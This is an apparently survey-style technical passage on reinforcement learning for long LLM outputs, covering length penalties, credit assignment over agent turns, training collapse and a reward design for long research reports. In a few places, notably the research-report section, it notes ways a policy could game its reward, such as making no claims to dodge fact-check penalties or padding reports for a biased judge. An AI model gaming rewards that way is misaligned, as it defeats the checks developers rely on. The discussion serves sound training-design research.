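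Penalizing overlong answers more than wrong ones can make guessing better than continuing to reason. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that is too long. Suppose a policy has a 30% chance of solving a problem if it continues, and otherwise runs over the limit. Continuing has an expected reward of −0.4, so even a wrong guess now scores better. If wrong and overlong answers both scored 0, the expected reward for continuing would be 0.3.

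The simplest rule, giving zero reward to outputs over a fixed length, can work well if developers adapt the rest of the training. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, applied it to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 4,000 tokens. At first, on nearly half of the problems, all 16 of the model's answers scored zero. The researchers dropped problems whose answers all scored the same, normalized advantages across the whole batch, and let rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" gain probability faster. Outputs became over 70% shorter without losing accuracy. When the researchers kept the problems with identical scores, outputs settled at about 2,000 tokens because easy problems dominated the updates. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) later adopted the same reward rule.

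Training can also force the model to finish. The recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) interrupts the reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens with a phrase such as "Okay, time is up", so that the model gives an answer the program can check. Replacing the interruptions with a gradual penalty did not improve performance in a comparison using 16,000 GPU-hours.

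Rewarding length directly can push outputs past the length limit and hurt performance. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports a test in which the reward included the output's length as a share of the maximum. By step 54, 52.9% of outputs exceeded the limit, and performance had dropped severely.

### Why correct answers tend to be shorter

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, found that correct answers were shorter than incorrect ones for all four models they examined. The table shows average lengths in tokens for a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and for Phi-4, which doesn't reason at such length:

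| Model | Test | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 3,204 | 10,436 |
| | AIME 2024 | 6,953 | 14,576 |
| | MMLU-STEM | 818 | 1,377 |
| Phi-4 | MATH-500 | 529 | 1,107 |
| | AIME 2024 | 932 | 1,333 |
| | MMLU-STEM | 383 | 406 |

These averages combine different problems, so difficulty alone could explain the gap. Suppose half of the problems are easy, and the model solves 90% of them and always writes 2,000 tokens. The other half are hard, and it solves 10% of them and always writes 12,000 tokens. Correct answers then average 3,000 tokens and incorrect ones 11,000, even though length has no effect on whether the model solves any given problem.

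Failure can also make answers longer, because a model that reaches a dead end may keep trying or repeat itself until it hits the limit. Fatemi and colleagues argue that training adds to this effect. PPO's λ setting controls how far back from the end a final score directly affects the advantages. If the value function always predicts zero and λ is 0.95, a common choice, the advantages from a final score of −0.5 add up to about −10 at any length. That averages −0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens and −0.001 over 10,000, so training discourages each token less, on average, when the failed answer is longer. When the researchers trained a model on four problems it never solved, its loss fell as its answers grew. This is weak evidence that training caused the growth, because dividing the same penalty by a greater length reduces the average loss whatever made the answers longer.

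Changing the length limit is a better test of what shortening does. Mu and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2024 AIME. It got 55.3% right with a limit of 32,768 tokens and 39.3% with a limit of 8,192. After they trained it with the shorter limit, it got 54.4% right with the longer limit and 51.7% with the shorter one. Before training, the model had got fewer answers right with the shorter limit because it was cut off. Training taught it to fit most of its solutions within that limit, but didn't make it more accurate with the longer one.

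Length can also change without correctness changing. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that training made answers longer even on easy problems that the model already solved every time. Identical scores produce no update, so the change must have come from training on other problems. The paper suggests that training on hard problems makes the model use words like "wait" more often, and that these words then trigger unnecessary reasoning on easy ones. DLER also shows that a model can use far fewer tokens without losing accuracy. These results don't show that shortening a particular solution makes it more likely to be right.

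### Credit over many turns

In one software engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. The chance of success can change abruptly between turns, which is a problem for GRPO because it uses the same baseline throughout a run.

Suppose a search agent succeeds 30% of the time overall, but only 10% of the time after a failed search. The ideal baseline after a failed search is about 0.1, but GRPO uses 0.3. The extra noise grows with the square of the error, which is 0.04 here. With no baseline, the squared error would be only 0.01. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this mismatch in a search task and found that it can worsen as the number of turns grows.

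Their method, published in July 2026, estimates which actions are typical of successful runs. A small language model turns each action and the situation before it into a point z, so that two search queries with the same meaning lie close together. The method then looks for a scoring function v that separates successful runs from the policy's current runs as clearly as possible:

$$\max_v\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{successful}}[v(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{current}}[v(z)] \quad \text{with} \quad |v(z)-v(z')| \le \|z-z'\|$$

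The condition on the right forces similar actions to have similar scores, which reduces noise. The method normalizes each action's score into a step advantage and averages it with GRPO's advantage for the whole run. The successful runs can come from the current policy or from a stored set that the initial policy produced.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine and to make items in a text game called TextCraft. The table shows the percentage of successes. The search figures are averages over seven sets of questions and three training runs:

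| Task | Parameters | PPO | GRPO | Hindsight, current successes | Hindsight, stored successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 3 billion | 34.6 | 34.7 | 37.5 | 39.2 |
| Search | 7 billion | 40.5 | 39.5 | 44.1 | 43.9 |
| TextCraft | 3 billion | 76 | 81 | 84 | 86 |
| TextCraft | 7 billion | 89 | 87 | 93 | 93 |

GRPO's reward collapsed abruptly during search training, while the hindsight method stayed stable. Calculating the step scores added only about 0.8% to the time per iteration, not counting the collection of stored successes. Jiang and colleagues conclude that stored successes work better than current ones, but this held only for the smaller model.

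Jiang and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model on the step scores alone, and it ended up only slightly worse. They suggest using this approach for open-ended tasks where outcomes are hard to score, but someone still has to decide which stored runs were successful. The method also rewards steps for resembling those in successful runs, so if these runs often begin with a polite but useless message, that message gets a high score. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method adds some bias to reduce noise.

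Researchers can test whether an action helped by going back to the moment before it, trying an alternative and comparing the results. For an agent, they have to restore the website or database as well as the text. Zhang's survey proves that without restoring these or making strong assumptions, researchers may not even be able to tell from records of text, actions and results whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent uses one payment method when a hidden server setting is on and another when it is off, and every payment succeeds. The records don't show what would have happened if the agent had used the other method.

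### Why training collapses

In June 2026, Shan and colleagues compared several algorithms on the same 8-billion-parameter model. One of them, REINFORCE++, did about as well as GRPO on code but collapsed on both agent tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online store, its score fell from 0.327 to zero by step 80. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, its score peaked at 0.175 at step 40 and fell to 0.035 by step 101. The paper gives the untrained model's WebShop score as 0.327 here but as 8.13% in its main results, so the two figures probably come from different measures or test sets.

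Shan and colleagues attribute the collapse of REINFORCE++ to early tokens accumulating rewards from all later ones, which they say makes the noise grow exponentially with length. This can't be the whole explanation. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every token gets the same total, as in GRPO, which reached 68.9% on WebShop. REINFORCE++ also applies a KL penalty at every token, and these penalties add up over a long sequence. They may have contributed to the collapse, but no experiment isolated their effect. Shan and colleagues also blame the lack of a value function, but GRPO doesn't have one either.

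Their own method, SC-GRPO, puts one of the policy's successful runs into the prompt and measures how much this changes the predicted probabilities at each token of another run. Where the change is large, the token counts more in the update:

$$w_t = \frac{D_t}{D_t + c}$$

Here D_t is the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the successful run, and c is usually set so that three quarters of tokens have a weight below one half. The weight depends on the text before a token, not on the token or what follows it, which largely avoids the bias that weights based on later text can introduce. SC-GRPO reached 77.9% on WebShop and 22.4% on AppWorld, compared with 71.5% and 14.0% for DAPO. SC-GRPO needs successful runs, and on code it did worse than GRPO when the researchers also used the weights in groups with only one success. Outputs had at most 12,288 tokens, far fewer than in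 many agent runs.

Training can also become unstable because the policy changes between writing an output and learning from it. To save time, developers often sample a large batch of outputs and make several updates from it. By the last update, the current policy might no longer write the text it is learning from. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, a paper from October 2026, show that the exact correction at token t multiplies the changes in probability for every token so far:

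$$\mathcal{R}_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\mu(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here μ is the policy that generated the output and π is the current one. GRPO uses only the last factor, so it doesn't account for how much less likely the preceding text may have become under π. But the exact correction is too noisy for long outputs. If the logarithms of the factors vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the correction has a variance of 0.5 after 1,000 tokens, 54 after 10,000 and almost 3,000 after 20,000.

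Cai and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of the factors, and stop updating a token when this mean moves too far from 1 in the direction of the update. The permitted range narrows from 20% at the first token to 0.03–0.04% at the last. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with outputs of up to 20,000 tokens and compared it with ten other algorithms. These are the average scores for four of them:

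| Algorithm | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7% | 52.4% |
| GSPO (one correction per output) | 35.1% | 53.7% |
| RIPO (one correction per token) | 40.5% | 57.2% |
| Cai and colleagues' method | 41.0% | 58.6% |

Training with GRPO and GSPO eventually collapsed in mathematics, while the new method kept improving. But its lead over RIPO is small, so correcting for the whole preceding text may not be essential. The geometric mean also hardly corrects the size of an update. If the current policy is 55 times as likely as the old one to write the first 10,000 tokens, the mean is only 1.0004. The method probably works mainly by excluding tokens where the policies have diverged, and training collapsed suddenly when the researchers removed this limit. They didn't test the method on agents.

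Drift is a separate problem from errors in the reward. It can occur even with a perfect judge, and correcting it would not make a bad judge more accurate.

### A 20,000-token research report

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to write 20,000-token research reports, which have no answer key. Each report has ten sections and 200 factual claims, and the model writes eight reports per question. The simplest design is GRPO with an LLM judge that reads all 160,000 tokens per question and gives each report one overall score. Judges given a rubric agreed with experts' average verdict on 71% of pairs of Chinese research reports about half this long, so the scores would be informative but often wrong.

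The developer could improve this design in several ways:

| Change | Accuracy | Bias | Noise | Location | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rubric learned from experts' preferences | Better | Longer reports may meet more criteria | Little change | None | Thousands of expert comparisons |
| Checking each claim against its source | Better for facts | Can favor safe, trivial claims | Lower for factual errors | Sentence | 200 checks per report |
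| Scoring each section | Depends on the judge | Can favor repetition | Lower | Section | 5.5 times as much reading |
| A gradual length penalty | No change | Limits growth in length | Fewer unfinished reports | None | May remove useful material |
| More reports per question | No change | No change | Lower | None | More writing and judging |
| Dividing the score among sentences | No change | Can add bias | Sometimes lower | Only what moved the judge's score | Up to thousands of extra scores |
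| Hindsight credit for searches | No change | Favors familiar actions | Lower | Action | A set of reports known to be good |

The figure for section scores is based on the judge rereading all earlier sections each time it scores a new one. It reads 2,000 tokens for the first section, 4,000 for the second and so on, which adds up to 110,000 per report instead of 20,000.

Checking claims is the most promising addition, because it brings in information from outside the report and shows where the errors are. But many of the claims it flags would be sound. Suppose 10 of the 200 claims are false, and the checker flags 80% of false claims and 5% of sound ones, as in the earlier example. On average, it will flag 8 false claims and 9.5 sound ones. If the developer adds a second, independent check with the same error rates and penalizes only claims that both checks flag, the penalty will fall on about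 6.4 false claims and 0.5 sound ones. A second check by the same model would probably repeat some of the first check's mistakes, so it would help less.

If each first check takes 500 tokens, the checker reads 100,000 tokens per report, or 800,000 per question. Checking a random quarter of the claims and multiplying their penalties by four would reduce this to 200,000 tokens per question. The average update would stay the same, but individual updates would be noisier.

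Claim checks can't be the only reward, because a policy could avoid every penalty by making no claims, and a report can omit the most important trial without saying anything false. The developer also needs a judge with a rubric to read the whole report for coverage, organization and contradictions. The rubric score can set an advantage for all tokens, and the penalty for a false claim can be subtracted only from the tokens in the sentence that makes it. If a good report has an advantage of +0.8 and the penalty is 1.5, the tokens in that sentence get −0.7, so training discourages that sentence and encourages the rest.

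The developer also has to control length. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's outputs grew without bound when it was trained on rubric scores without a length penalty. Its reasoning shrank to almost nothing with plain GRPO, while rubric scores and a length penalty together kept length stable. For the research reports, a penalty could begin at 20,000 tokens and reach its maximum at 24,000. Reports that reach the limit should count as failures, because masking them would let the policy avoid a bad score by never writing a conclusion. The penalty doesn't correct any bias toward longer reports in the judge's scores below 20,000 tokens, so the developer should also test the judge on padded and unpadded versions of the same reports.

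This combination seems a better first choice than section scores, which take about as much compute as checking every claim and can miss factual errors. It would still be poor at showing which section is badly organized. No experiment has tested it at this length, so the developer should test the judge and the claim checker before training. One test could use 100 good reports and ten copies of each, with a false claim planted in a different section of each copy. Scoring all 1,100 texts once would require reading 22 million tokens, as many as scoring the reports for 25 questions section by section.
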